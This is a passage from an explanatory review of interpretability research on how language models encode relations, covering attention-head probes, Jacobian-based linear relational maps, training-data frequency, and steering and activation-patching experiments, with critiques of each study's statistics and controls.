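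The model receives a sentence with both names blanked out and then has to write it in full. The probe reads the activations just before the model writes the second name. The blanked version comes first because the model processes text from left to right, and some sentences reveal the relation only after the second name. One sentence describes a woman as the wife of the actor Jackie Shroff and the mother of Tiger Shroff. The correct label for the two men is "child", even though the sentence contains neither that word nor "father".

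The study's main question is which activations to probe. Attention in each layer consists of several heads, and each head collects its own information from earlier tokens. At position $t$, head $h$ adds

$$\Delta_h(t) = W_h \sum_j a_h(t,j)\, v_h(j)$$

to the residual stream. Here $v_h(j)$ is what the head reads from token $j$, $a_h(t,j)$ is how much attention it pays to that token, and $W_h$ converts the result to the format of the residual stream. A probe on the attention output normally sees only the sum over all heads. Popovič and Färber also tried keeping the heads separate. With five relations and five training examples of each, the accuracies in per cent were:

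| Activations | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate heads | 90.3 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 89.7 |
| Separate heads, passed through the MLP | 90.0 | 90.9 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| Whole attention state | 83.7 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 75.1 |
| Whole MLP state | 85.8 | 86.4 | 85.9 | 80.4 |
| Separate heads, first entity only | 65.0 | 65.2 | 64.6 | 65.3 |

Guessing would give 20%. The last row uses only what the heads read from the final token of the first name, so much of the information must come from other words. The probes show that the relation is decodable, but specialised systems classify relations better, exceeding 97% on a harder version of this task.

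Separate heads lost their advantage when the probe had only one example of each relation, reaching 42.8% in Llama 8B against 58.9% for the whole attention state. Popovič and Färber's method of choosing features probably contributes to this. They rank each feature by how well it separates one relation's training examples from the others, and keep the best 3,000 per relation. Llama 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each and 4,096 dimensions per head, or about 4.2 million features. With one example of each of five relations, a useless feature has a one in five chance of ranking the right example first, so roughly 840,000 features could get a perfect score by luck. With five examples of each, the chance of ranking all five right examples first is 1 in 53,130, or about 79 features.

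### Which relations are easy?

Popovič and Färber then made the probe choose among all 16 relations, again from five examples of each. Macro-F1 ranged from 66.8% in Qwen3 to 72.1% in Llama 8B, where guessing would give about 6%. The average hides large differences, as these relations in Llama 8B show:

| Relation | F1 (%) | Distinct objects in Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| Constellation | 99.2 | 88 |
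| Voice type | 90.7 | 96 |
| Crosses | 89.6 | 15,572 |
| Member of | 64.1 | 79,764 |
| Child | 47.6 | 1,216,423 |
| Mother | 46.5 | 371,609 |
| Spouse | 40.7 | 826,642 |
| Part of | 39.8 | 576,931 |

Precision was lower for relations with many possible objects in Wikidata, an open database of facts, and for relations whose entities tend to be linked in more than one way. It was higher when a relation's sentences used similar words and when the probe's evidence came from fewer heads. Popovič and Färber acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations. There are only 16 relations, and several are high or low on most of these measures at once, so the correlations are useful for little more than deciding what to test.

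Another explanation is that the probe could do well on the easy relations by detecting the type of entity that comes next, which the model has to predict just before the second name. Only one of the 16 relations fits a constellation, so the type alone identifies it. "Child", "mother" and "spouse" all fit a person, and a probe that guessed among those three would be right a third of the time, not far below the actual scores. Comparing only relations with the same entity types, such as these three, would test this explanation.

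### Testing for telltale words

A probe might also recognise "crosses" from words like "bridge", which often accompany the relation but don't state it. To check, Popovič and Färber split the probe's score into contributions from individual tokens, which they could do because the probe and the sum over tokens in the formula for $\Delta_h(t)$ are both linear. They then calculated which words were typical of each relation in the training examples and compared these with the token contributions.

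The rank correlation between a token's contribution and how typical it was averaged 0.10 to 0.12. Between 5% and 8% of the probe's errors strongly followed the typical words. They conclude that typical words contribute to the probe's decisions but don't determine most of them.

That conclusion is reasonable for the errors, but the test provides little evidence about correct answers, where a successful shortcut would appear. Five examples per relation are also few for deciding which words are typical, which would weaken any correlation. Still, 48% to 49% of the positive evidence fell on words typical of the predicted relation. A bag-of-words classifier trained on the same examples would show more directly how well the words alone predict the relation.

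### How the two studies compare

Diera and Scherp prevent a probe from reusing words, but their training and test sentences share the same three templates. Popovič and Färber use much more varied, natural sentences, but many of these state the relation outright. Popovič and Färber also don't describe preventing an entity from appearing in both the training and test examples. This probably matters little with five training examples per relation. Even when the object is a constellation, it would have only about a 6% chance of appearing in those five examples if all 88 constellations were equally common.

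They also use different features. Diera and Scherp average over all tokens. In "The word A relates to B", only the last word can attend to both A and B, so at most about one token in six can contain the result of comparing them. Popovič and Färber read a single position and keep the attention heads separate, which raised accuracy by 4 to 15 points compared with using the whole attention state. This difference may explain why attention looks relatively weak in Diera and Scherp's Llama results, though nobody has tried separate heads on their word pairs.

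Only Diera and Scherp report results for each layer. Popovič and Färber pool features from all layers into one probe, so their accuracies can't show at which layer a relation first becomes readable. Neither study includes spatial relations such as "left of" or measures whether changing a relation's representation changes the model's answer. A model may answer poorly even when a probe succeeds. Cao (2024) compared 16 language models with people on questions about word relations and found that the models performed significantly worse.

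## Is a relation also a linear map from subject to object?

A relation can be a function from subject to object, such as one that maps France to Paris, as well as a category that a probe can detect. For about half of the relations researchers first tested, one matrix and one constant vector approximate this function well. However, recent work suggests that a map's success depends largely on how strongly the subject is associated with the object, and less on the relation itself.

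### From derivatives to a map

Around 2000, Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed representing relations as matrices, which they called linear relational embeddings. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such matrices in language models that nobody had designed to contain them. Their approximation is

$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

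where $s$ is the hidden state at the subject's last token after some early or middle layer, and $o$ is the final-layer hidden state from which the model predicts the object's first token. $W$ is a matrix, $b$ a vector and $\beta$ a single number. The model's real computation $F$ from $s$ to $o$ passes through many non-linear layers, so nothing guarantees that one $W$ and one $b$ will suit every subject.

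Hernandez and colleagues don't train $W$ as they would a probe. They calculate it from the model's Jacobian, a table of derivatives that gives how much each number in $o$ changes when each number in $s$ changes slightly:

1. They take eight subject-object pairs for a relation, and write a prompt for each subject that lists the other seven pairs first.
2. They compute the Jacobian $J_i$ at each subject's hidden state $s_i$ and average the eight matrices to get $W$.
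3. They average $F(s_i) - J_i s_i$ over the same subjects to get $b$.

The resulting slope is too shallow. In four relations they checked, the model's output changed 2.5 to 4.3 times as much between subjects as $W$ predicted. The factor $\beta$, set to 2.25 for all relations in GPT-J, compensates for this.

Suppose hidden states have only two dimensions and Spain is the single example subject, with $s = (1, 1)$ and $o = (0.5, 0.5)$. Let the Jacobian there be

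$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Then $Ws = (0.5, 1.5)$, so $b = (0.5, 0.5) - (0.5, 1.5) = (0, -1)$. With $\beta = 2$, the map sends France, at $(2, 1)$, to $2 \times (1, 2) + (0, -1) = (2, 3)$. If the first number is the model's score for "Rome" and the second its score for "Paris", the answer is Paris. Italy, at $(3, 0)$, goes to $(3, 2)$, which gives Rome. Without the factor of 2, France would go to $(1, 1)$, a tie between Rome and Paris.

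### Faithfulness and causality

Hernandez and colleagues use two tests for each map, one of which is faithfulness, or how often the map's top token for a new subject matches the model's own. A map could therefore score well by matching wrong answers, but they used only facts that the model got right.

Causality tests whether the inverted map gives an edit that changes the model's answer. To make the model treat France as if its capital were Rome, they calculate

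$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

where $o'$ is the output for Italy. In the example, $o' - o = (1, -1)$ and $\Delta s = (2, -2)$. They add $\Delta s$ to the subject's hidden state, let the model run on, and count a success if "Rome" becomes its top prediction. Dividing by $\beta$ as well would move France exactly onto Italy, but they found that larger edits work better. In a real model they invert only the strongest directions of $W$, because a full inverse would amplify noise in the weak ones.

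They tested 47 relations, with more than 10,000 facts, in GPT-J, GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B. In GPT-J the results included:

| Relation | Distinct objects | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Occupation to stereotyped gender | 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Athlete to sport | 5 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| City to country | 21 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
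| Star to constellation | 31 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Person to mother | 962 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Person to father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company to CEO | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Hernandez and colleagues report good maps for 48% of the relations. The worst failures were mostly on relations whose objects are names of people or companies, even though GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of dozens of companies. They suggest that there may be too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer. Adding a constant vector to $s$, or fitting an ordinary regression to the same eight examples, matched the model less often than the Jacobian-based map did.

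The causality scores are higher than the faithfulness scores, averaging 0.81 against 0.59, but they are weaker evidence for a linear relation than they look. A derivative can be used to find small input changes that move the output in a given direction, even when the function is non-linear. In "city to country", the map predicts fewer than half of the answers, yet edits based on it succeed 89% of the time. Such an edit shows that the model uses the subject's hidden state to choose the object. It doesn't show that the model uses a representation of "capital of", because the edit doesn't change the relation stated in the prompt.

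Hernandez and colleagues take the correlation of 0.84 between the two scores across relations as support for the maps. But they chose $\beta$ to make the scores agree, and chose the layer and the number of inverted directions to maximise causality. With $\beta = 1$, the correlation was 0.58.

### Layers and wording

The map for "plays the sport of" worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J, but its faithfulness collapsed in later layers. When Hernandez and colleagues removed the relation's words from the prompt, so that the sport came straight after the athlete's name, faithfulness kept improving in the later layers. They suggest that the late layers at the subject's position discard information about the subject to make room for predicting the next word, which in a normal prompt is "plays".

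*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* replaces the Jacobian with a trained probe. The probe receives the hidden state of a sentence presented without a question. It is trained to reproduce the probabilities that the model gives to each possible answer when the prompt also includes a question about the sentence, such as what tense it is in. The probe has the same softmax form as a logistic-regression probe, but its targets are the model's answer probabilities. Training minimises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's probabilities and the probe's, which measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero when they are identical.

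The study used four datasets of roughly 8,000 to 10,000 sentences, labelled for language, tense, subjectivity and truth. At layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's answers matched the model's with an F1 score of 0.98 for language, above 0.90 for tense and truth, and 0.88 for subjectivity. The model's own answers about subjectivity were slightly worse than always naming the more common class, so a probe can predict a model's mistakes. For Gemma 2 2B, the language score was much lower (0.62). Gemma's answers about subjectivity hardly varied, so that test is almost meaningless.

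In Llama, language and tense were easy to predict in early layers, while truth and subjectivity were easiest to predict in the middle layers. Wording had a modest effect in Llama. Asking the language question in Italian lowered the score by 6.7 points, and changing the answer options for truth from "True/False" to "Yes/No" or "Valid/Invalid" made almost no difference. Gemma was more sensitive to both changes. However, each set of answer words needs its own probe, so the results for truth don't show that one map works for every wording.

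The Jacobian method came close to the trained KL-based probe only on truth, which the study takes as a sign that the Jacobian method misses linear structure. That is plausible, but the methods used different prompts, and in two cases the Jacobian method's prompt left the model strongly biased towards particular answers. The trained probe's task is also easier, because it chooses among 2 to 20 listed answers, while a map from subject to object has to find the right token in the whole vocabulary. The probe's success is therefore little evidence about relations such as "mother".

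### Do different relations have different maps?

In GPT-J, 47 separate matrices contain about 788 million numbers. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, replaced them with a tensor network, a few small arrays that all relations share and that produce a matrix when given a vector for the relation. Networks with less than a million parameters scored higher than the Jacobian-based maps, whose average was 0.41. (They compare a map's answer with the true object, not the model's answer, so their faithfulness scores aren't comparable with those of Hernandez and colleagues.)

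Some of that advantage may come from memorising facts, because Christ and colleagues trained the networks on the correct objects. In 34 of the 47 relations, the networks did at least as well on new subjects as a baseline that always guesses the most common object. In a larger set of 79 relations, they averaged 0.42 on new subjects, compared with 0.30 for the baseline.

To find out why the matrices compress so well, Christ and colleagues applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Several maps scored above 0.7 on a relation other than their own. The maps from occupations, university degrees and personality traits to gender partly worked for each other, and the map to a word's first letter worked for superlatives, many of which start with the same token as the adjective. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as gender or country,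 rather than individual relations. This explanation fits the pattern well, but the overlap between the gender maps is weak evidence for it, because with only two possible answers, a map that always gives the more common one can score well on all three relations.

### Frequency in the training data

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), Merullo, Smith and colleagues tested whether common facts are more likely to have linear maps. They used factual relations from the 2023 dataset in GPT-J and two OLMo models, whose training data is public. For OLMo, they counted how often each subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence, across about 2 trillion tokens, and fitted maps at eight points during training.

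The logarithm of this count, averaged over a relation's pairs, correlated with causality at 0.82. Counts of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59) correlated less strongly. Average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations whose subjects and objects occurred together in the training data more than 1,097 times for GPT-J, 1,998 for OLMo-7B and 4,447 for OLMo-1B. A relation that passed the threshold early in training usually had a good map by then, so the total amount of training seemed to matter little.

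Models also answer questions about frequent facts well, and accuracy correlated with causality at 0.74. But OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time, even though stars occurred with their constellations only 21 times on average. Causality for this relation was only 44%. A model can evidently answer questions about rare facts correctly even when a linear map captures the relation poorly. However, the study did not change the training data, so frequency could be a sign of something else that makes a relation linear.

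### How one vector could hold many answers

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, offer a theory of how linear maps could arise. They consider a one-layer transformer that has to memorise $R$ relations, each of which pairs $N$ subjects one-to-one with $N$ answers. They prove that a subject's embedding can hold all $R$ answers side by side, in blocks, while a small MLP selects the block that the prompt asks for. The embedding needs

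$$d = 6R\log N + 1$$

dimensions, so its size grows slowly with the number of subjects. Once the relation is fixed, selecting a block amounts to multiplying by a matrix of zeros and ones, and a linear map would capture it exactly.

In their experiments on synthetic facts, trained networks learned a similar solution. When the researchers froze the MLP and gave the subjects suitable new embeddings, it also worked on entirely new facts, so it had learned to select answers rather than store them.

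In the theory, a linear map could recover the answer even though every subject has its own. This weakens the idea that relations such as "mother" fail because they have too many possible answers. The theory doesn't explain why GPT-J fails to encode mothers this way, but it makes rarity a more plausible explanation than the number of names.

### Predicting a map's success without the relation

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, published this October, tested whether the subject alone determines how well a map will work. They used a neutral prompt, such as "France is known for", and calculated Jacobians $J_i$ at other subjects of the same type, here other countries. For an entity $e$ their "entity lens" computes

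$$\mathrm{mean}_i\,[J_i(s_e - s_i)]$$

and ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the result favours it. The lens thus lists what the model is inclined to associate with France in particular. A relation's score depends on how high the model's answer to the relation's question ranks in this list for a typical subject. The lens never receives the question or any example answers.

Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the usual maps. These are some of the relations, with lens scores converted to approximate ranks:

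| Relation | Typical rank of the answer | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| City to country | 3 | 0.89 |
| Country to capital | 7 | 0.88 |
| Athlete to sport | 17 | 0.95 |
| Person to occupation | 550 | 0.71 |
| President to birth year | 28,000 | 0.74 |
| Person to father | 5,100 | 0.07 |
| Company to CEO | 32,000 | 0.05 |

The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when Rohweder and colleagues left out any one type of subject, and it rose slightly when they controlled for the number of subjects per answer. They conclude that a map works to the extent that the subject already evokes the answer. This fits the frequency result, since a subject and object that often occur together should evoke each other. It also fits Hernandez and colleagues' earlier observation that their maps worked about as well on hidden states from prompts that contained only the subject.

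Rohweder and colleagues also took the maps apart. They chose 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, so that one answer couldn't satisfy both questions, and 24 athletes. Then they combined the $b$ of one relation with the $W$ of the other, or with the output of a simpler lens that omits the subtraction. The table counts correct answers:

| Relation named by $b$ | Subjects | Own $W$ | Other relation's $W$ | Entity lens | $b$ alone |
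|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position in sport | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The matrix for largest cities still produced capitals when combined with the $b$ for capitals. So in these maps $b$ mostly determines which relation the map computes, and $W$ supplies information about the subject. But $W$ isn't interchangeable between all relations. With a matrix for currencies, the map produced only 6 capitals and 5 largest cities.

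Grammatical relations seem to work differently. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) removed $b$ from maps in GPT-J. Faithfulness fell only from 95% to 90% for 14 relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, but from 61% to 40% for other relations. Without $b$, the matrix itself must determine which word form the map produces. Rohweder and colleagues excluded such relations because "known for" makes little sense for a verb, so their conclusion covers only facts about named entities.

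Even for these, the evidence is uneven. The correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.74 across the seven models tested and was lowest in GPT-J, the main model of the 2023 study. In Qwen3 8B, adding a line break to the prompt raised it from 0.34 to 0.66. A simpler method that decodes the subject's hidden state directly reached 0.79 in the same model. Birth years are a clear exception, since the map is right about three times in four even though a president's name barely evokes the year.

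The lens is also much worse at predicting which facts within a relation the map will get right. The median correlation was 0.24, and for universities it was negative (−0.40). If maps work because subjects evoke their answers, the correlation should hold for individual facts too. Rohweder and colleagues blame the dataset, with some justification. The model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, and it associated the name of an obscure actor, Thommessen, with a law firm known for digital whistleblowing. A cleaner dataset would show whether the correlation for individual facts is really so weak.

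If the explanation is right, a faithful map from countries to capitals is mainly evidence that "Paris" is easy to read from the hidden state for "France", and the constant vector $b$ is the best candidate for a representation of the relation. However, Rohweder and colleagues recombined parts of their approximation and decoded the result without putting anything back into the model. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that the model stores the relation in a separate vector.

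## Does adding or swapping a relation representation change what the model says?

Adding or swapping a relation representation sometimes changes what the model says. Researchers add a vector to a model's hidden state (steering) or replace the hidden state with one from another run (activation patching), and look at what the model writes. Patching can make a model subtract in a word problem that requires addition. The evidence for equation types and spatial relations is weaker, mainly because the studies lack important controls.

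### Steering step by step

Steering changes the hidden state $h$ at some layer to

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is a vector meant to represent the relation category and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. To steer a model towards perimeter equations, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Collect hidden states at one layer for perimeter equations and for other equations, and use the difference between the two averages as $v$.
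2. Run the model on new prompts up to that layer, add $\alpha v$ at one or more tokens, and let the remaining layers run normally.
3. Count how often the model writes a perimeter equation with and without the added vector.

A higher count with the vector isn't enough to show that the model uses the relation representation, because adding any large vector disturbs the model and changes some of its answers. Repeating the experiment with random vectors of the same length controls for this. In thousands of dimensions, though, a random vector is nearly at right angles to any given direction the model uses, so a vector for another category, such as area equations, is a stricter control.

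The researcher should also try several strengths $\alpha$. If $v$ controls the equation type, the effect should grow with $\alpha$ over some range, and a negative $\alpha$ should make perimeter equations rarer. At high strengths the model may just repeat "perimeter", which a keyword search would count as a success, so the researcher also has to check that the text still makes sense.

### Activation patching step by step

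Patching takes the new hidden state from a real run, so the researcher doesn't have to construct a vector. Suppose that in one problem someone has 5 apples and buys 3 more, so the answer is 8, and in another someone has 5 apples and eats 3, so the answer is 2.

1. Run the model on the addition problem (the "clean" run) and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on the subtraction problem (the "corrupted" run) and record its scores for "8" and "2".
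3. Run the subtraction problem again, but replace the hidden state at one layer and token with the saved one.
4. Let the later layers finish, and compare the scores.

These scores are logits, the numbers that softmax turns into probabilities. If $D$ is the logit of "8" minus the logit of "2", the patching effect that Cheng and colleagues use is

$$e = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

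An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean preference. If $D$ is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends logit differences because most patching effects add up in logits, while probabilities exaggerate changes near a threshold. If "8" and "2" are the only candidates, raising the logit difference $D$ from −4 to 0 moves the probability of "8" from 2% to 50%. Raising $D$ to 4 moves it to 98%, and raising $D$ to 8 adds less than two percentage points.

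Patching experiments also need controls. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends patching unrelated hidden states for comparison and repeating the experiment on new families of prompts.

### Sufficient or necessary?

If adding a perimeter vector makes a model write perimeter equations, the vector is sufficient to produce them in that setting, but it may not be necessary. The model might normally produce the equation through a separate path that starts at the word "perimeter" in the prompt, and might write the same equation even if the vector's direction were removed.

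According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, patching a clean state into a corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching a corrupted state into a clean run tests whether the original state was necessary. However, patching a state from a subtraction problem into an addition problem both removes addition and supplies subtraction, and either could change the answer. A proper test of necessity therefore has to remove the information without supplying a competing relation.

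Failed interventions are also hard to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the copied state may not fit its new context, or that several redundant circuits may produce the behaviour.

### Four perimeter equations in twenty runs

*Concept Probing in Large LLMs* reports a small steering experiment on the fence problem in Phi-2, where equation type is readable from layer 4 onward. The model wrote a perimeter equation in 4 of 20 runs with steering at layer 8 and strength 4, and in 0 of 20 without steering. Zhang describes this as a real but partial causal effect.

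Chance could easily explain it. If steering did nothing, the four perimeter equations could have fallen anywhere among the 40 runs. There are 91,390 ways to choose four runs out of 40, and in 4,845 of them all four are steered runs:

$$\frac{\binom{20}{4}}{\binom{40}{4}} = \frac{4845}{91390} \approx 0.053$$

This is the one-sided p-value of Fisher's exact test. Including the equally extreme result in the other direction doubles it to about 0.11, above the usual threshold of 0.05. One more perimeter equation would have lowered the two-sided value to 0.047. The evidence is weaker if Zhang tried several layers and strengths and reported the best. Zhang also reports no comparison with random vectors.

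The baseline is also surprising, because none of the 20 unsteered runs contained a perimeter equation, even though these equations were common enough in Phi-2's solutions to the fence problem for Zhang to train a probe on them. Zhang may have used different prompts for the steering runs or counted the equations more strictly.

Steering at layer 16 had no effect, although a probe can still read the equation type there. Zhang calls this a "dead zone" where later layers no longer use the information. But if layer 16 also produced 0 perimeter equations in 20 runs, comparing it with layer 8 gives the same p-values as before, so the experiment is too small to show that the two layers differ.

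The push at layer 16 may also have been too weak. Vectors in the residual stream usually get longer in later layers. Attention and the MLP rescale the hidden state before using it, so the size of a push matters only relative to the hidden state's length. If the hidden state had a length of 20 at layer 8 and 60 at layer 16, a push of length 4 at right angles to it would turn it by 11 degrees at layer 8 but only 4 degrees at layer 16. Zhang doesn't report the actual lengths.

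A better experiment would set the strength as a fraction of the hidden state's length and raise it until the text starts to become incoherent. If perimeter equations never became more common at layer 16, Zhang's explanation would be much more convincing.

### A perfect probe that can't correct the sums

*Vanilla Steering for LLM Arithmetic*, another of Zhang's project pages, describes an experiment on five-digit addition in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The model got about 87% of the sums wrong. At layer 4, a linear probe on the "=" token perfectly separated the sums the model would get right from those it would get wrong (AUROC 1.0).

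Zhang then tried to correct the wrong answers by steering towards the hidden states of correctly answered sums. One steering vector was the difference between the average hidden states of correctly and wrongly answered sums. Another came from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For comparison, Zhang also steered along the output direction (explained below) of the known correct digit.

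| Vector added | Layer | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, added once | 4 | 1.2% |
| PCA direction, added at every digit | 4 | 5.8% |
| PCA direction, with adaptive strength | 4 | 9.8% |
| Correct digit's output direction, strength 50 | 23 | 93% |
| Correct digit's output direction, strength 100 | 23 | 100% |

The probe-derived vectors had little chance of working because they encode whether the model will succeed, which may depend on something like how many carries the sum needs. Changing the model's representation of a sum from hard to easy doesn't give it the correct digits. Zhang didn't steer the model's representations of digits or carries, so the low success rate isn't evidence that they are unused. Some of the 9.8% may also be due to chance, since Zhang reports no comparison with random vectors.

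The 100% result follows from how the model produces its output. To score a digit $d$, the model multiplies the final hidden state by that digit's row $w_d$ of its output matrix. Leaving aside the final rescaling step, adding $\alpha w_c$ for the correct digit $c$ changes the score of every digit by

$$\Delta\,\text{logit}_d = \alpha\, w_c \cdot w_d$$

The correct digit gains $\alpha \lVert w_c \rVert^2$, which is more than any other digit gains as long as the rows are sufficiently different. It overtakes a wrong digit $d$ once

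$$\alpha > \frac{\text{logit}_d - \text{logit}_c}{\lVert w_c \rVert^2 - w_c \cdot w_d}$$

For example, if the gap in the numerator is 6 and the difference in the denominator is 0.2, any strength above 30 is enough. Zhang found that the median strength required was about 28 to 34, so it isn't surprising that a strength of 100 always worked. The same method could make the model write any wrong digit. It shows how the output matrix works but not how the model adds.

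### Steering "left of" and "behind"

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied sentences such as "The cup is above the table" in Llama-3.2-3B. They used 61 objects and six relations, and tested their probes on objects not seen in training. A linear probe on the last word reached 1.00 accuracy at layers 8, 16 and 24.

This is a weak test of spatial representation because attention may have just copied the relation's name to the last word, as with written operators. Separating the objects doesn't prevent this.

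Tehenan and colleagues also claim that opposite relations have opposite directions and that directions can be added, so "above" plus "right" gives "above and to the right". In the full hidden state at layer 24, the average cosine similarity between such sums and the directions for the combined relations was only 0.40. It rose to 0.99 after they used PCA to reduce the vectors to a few dimensions.

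PCA can make the geometry look neater than it is because it normally begins by subtracting the average of all the vectors. With only two vectors, this makes them exact opposites. The effect is weaker with six relations, but it could still have contributed to the rise in the similarity score for "in front" and "behind" as opposites, from 0.11 to 0.995.

For the causal test, they converted the PCA directions back into full-size vectors and added them at the final token just before the model answered. They then asked the model where the object was, and counted an answer as a success if it contained the intended relation. Each relation had 100 trials:

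| Relation | Successes |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

The overall success rate was 74.3%, and Tehenan and colleagues conclude that the model uses this spatial representation. They suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it consists of several tokens, but "to the left of" also has several words and worked every time. The single word "behind" did far worse than "in front of".

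The vector's direction clearly matters to some extent, since random disruption is unlikely to produce "above" in 100 of 100 trials. However, the vector may simply make the word "above" more likely, much as Zhang's output directions make a digit more likely, without changing the relation the model represents. Reversing the objects in the question would test this. The answer to "Where is the table relative to the cup?" should become "below" if steering makes the model represent the cup as above the table, but "above" if the vector only promotes the word. Tehenan and colleagues report neither this test nor a comparison with random vectors.

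### Relations as distances and directions

A probe for "left of" can't tell which of two objects is on the left. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, used a probe that can. A matrix $B$ maps the hidden states of two entities into a smaller space, where the probe computes

$$\delta_{ij} = B(h_i - h_j)$$

The length of $\delta_{ij}$ indicates how closely the entities are connected, and its direction indicates the type of relation. The probe measures how well $\delta_{ij}$ aligns with $p_r$, a prototype vector learned for each relation. Reversing the entities reverses $\delta_{ij}$, so "the ball is left of the plane" and "the plane is left of the ball" give opposite results.

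The texts described spatial layouts, family trees, metro maps, orderings of variables and interactions between people, with the relations listed in random order. Each text ended with a list of all the entities in a fixed order. The probe read the hidden states at this final list, so it could not use how close two names were in the description.

In Llama 3 8B, the probe did best around layers 12 to 15. Its rank correlation with the true structure was about 0.80 for distances and between 0.50 and 0.70 for relation types. In an untrained copy of the model, both correlations were near zero. The probe's scores fell only modestly on new wordings, such as "leftward of". They fell much more on new entity names but stayed well above the baseline. The relation scores for family trees were already fairly high in early layers, probably because first names reveal gender.

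Diego-Simón and colleagues then compared the probe's errors with the model's answers to questions about 500 structures. Larger errors in relation type were correlated with lower logits for the correct answer, while errors in distance were not. This is consistent with the model using the directions, but a confusing description could also make both the probe and the model less accurate even if the model doesn't use them.

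For the intervention, they converted a relation's prototype back into a vector $v$ in the model's hidden state and added it to the state of the correct answer's token. In the probe's space, this changes the difference between that entity and any other to

$$\delta'_{ij} = \delta_{ij} + \alpha p_r$$

Steering with a positive $\alpha$ raises the probe's score for the relation, and a negative $\alpha$ lowers it. In the middle layers, a positive $\alpha$ also raised the probability of the correct answer, and a negative one lowered it. Steering worked best in roughly the layers where the relations were easiest to read with a probe.

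Testing both adding and subtracting the vector is a good control, because a change that only disrupted the model would presumably lower the answer's probability in both cases. But the vector might also make an entity a more likely answer to any question, perhaps by making its name more prominent. Researchers could test for this by adding the "above" prototype when the question is about "left of", which should help much less if the effect is specific to the relation. They could also add the vector to a wrong entity's token and check whether the model then names that entity.

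### Moving an operation into another problem

Patching provides the best evidence here that a model uses a relation-like representation. Cheng and colleagues applied it to word problems generated from 1,200 templates. They found that in Llama-3 8B, the implied operation reaches the last token first, followed by the numbers, and then the model does the calculation.

They tested this order by copying the last token's hidden state between problems that differed in both operation and numbers. For example, they copied from a problem that requires 5 + 3 into one that requires 11 − 7. The order of the stages predicts a different result at each one:

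| Patched layer | Information in the copied state | Answer that should become more likely |
|---|---|---|
| 13–14 | Addition | 18 (11 + 7) |
| 15–16 | Addition and, increasingly, the numbers 5 and 3 | 8 (5 + 3) |
| 18 | Everything needed for the calculation | 8 (5 + 3) |

The results matched. The log-probability of 18 began to rise when the patch was applied at layer 13, peaked at layer 14, and then fell as the copied state began to include the other problem's numbers. The log-probability of 8 kept rising until layer 18.

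The increase for 18 can't come from the patch transferring a finished answer, because 18 isn't the answer to either problem. The later layers must have combined the copied operation with the numbers 11 and 7.

In a second experiment, Cheng and colleagues copied the hidden state from a problem without numbers, whose answer was "x − y", into a problem that required 5 + 3. From layer 13, this shifted the model's preference from 8 towards 2, the result of 5 − 3, and at layer 15 the model preferred 2. The model was about to write "x" in the source problem, so there was no reason for the copied state to contain the answer 2. The result was nearly the same when the two problems came from unrelated templates, so a shared phrase is unlikely to have caused the effect. Copying multiplication and division also worked.

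They found the same order in Qwen2.5 7B, where the operation appeared at layers 18 to 20 and the calculation started around layers 22 and 23. In Qwen2.5 14B, the operation appeared at layers 29 to 32 and the calculation started around layer 36. The operation appeared more than 60% of the way through both Qwen models, proportionally later than in Llama.

These experiments replace the whole hidden state at one token, so they show that something in the state determines the operation but don't identify a direction. A probe trained on the same state might read a different part of it. The problems also had only one or two operations, and Llama solved just 16.5% of those with two.

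### How an intervention can work for the wrong reason

To locate a relation more precisely, researchers can patch a single direction and leave the rest of the hidden state unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can change the model's answer even when the model doesn't normally use that direction.

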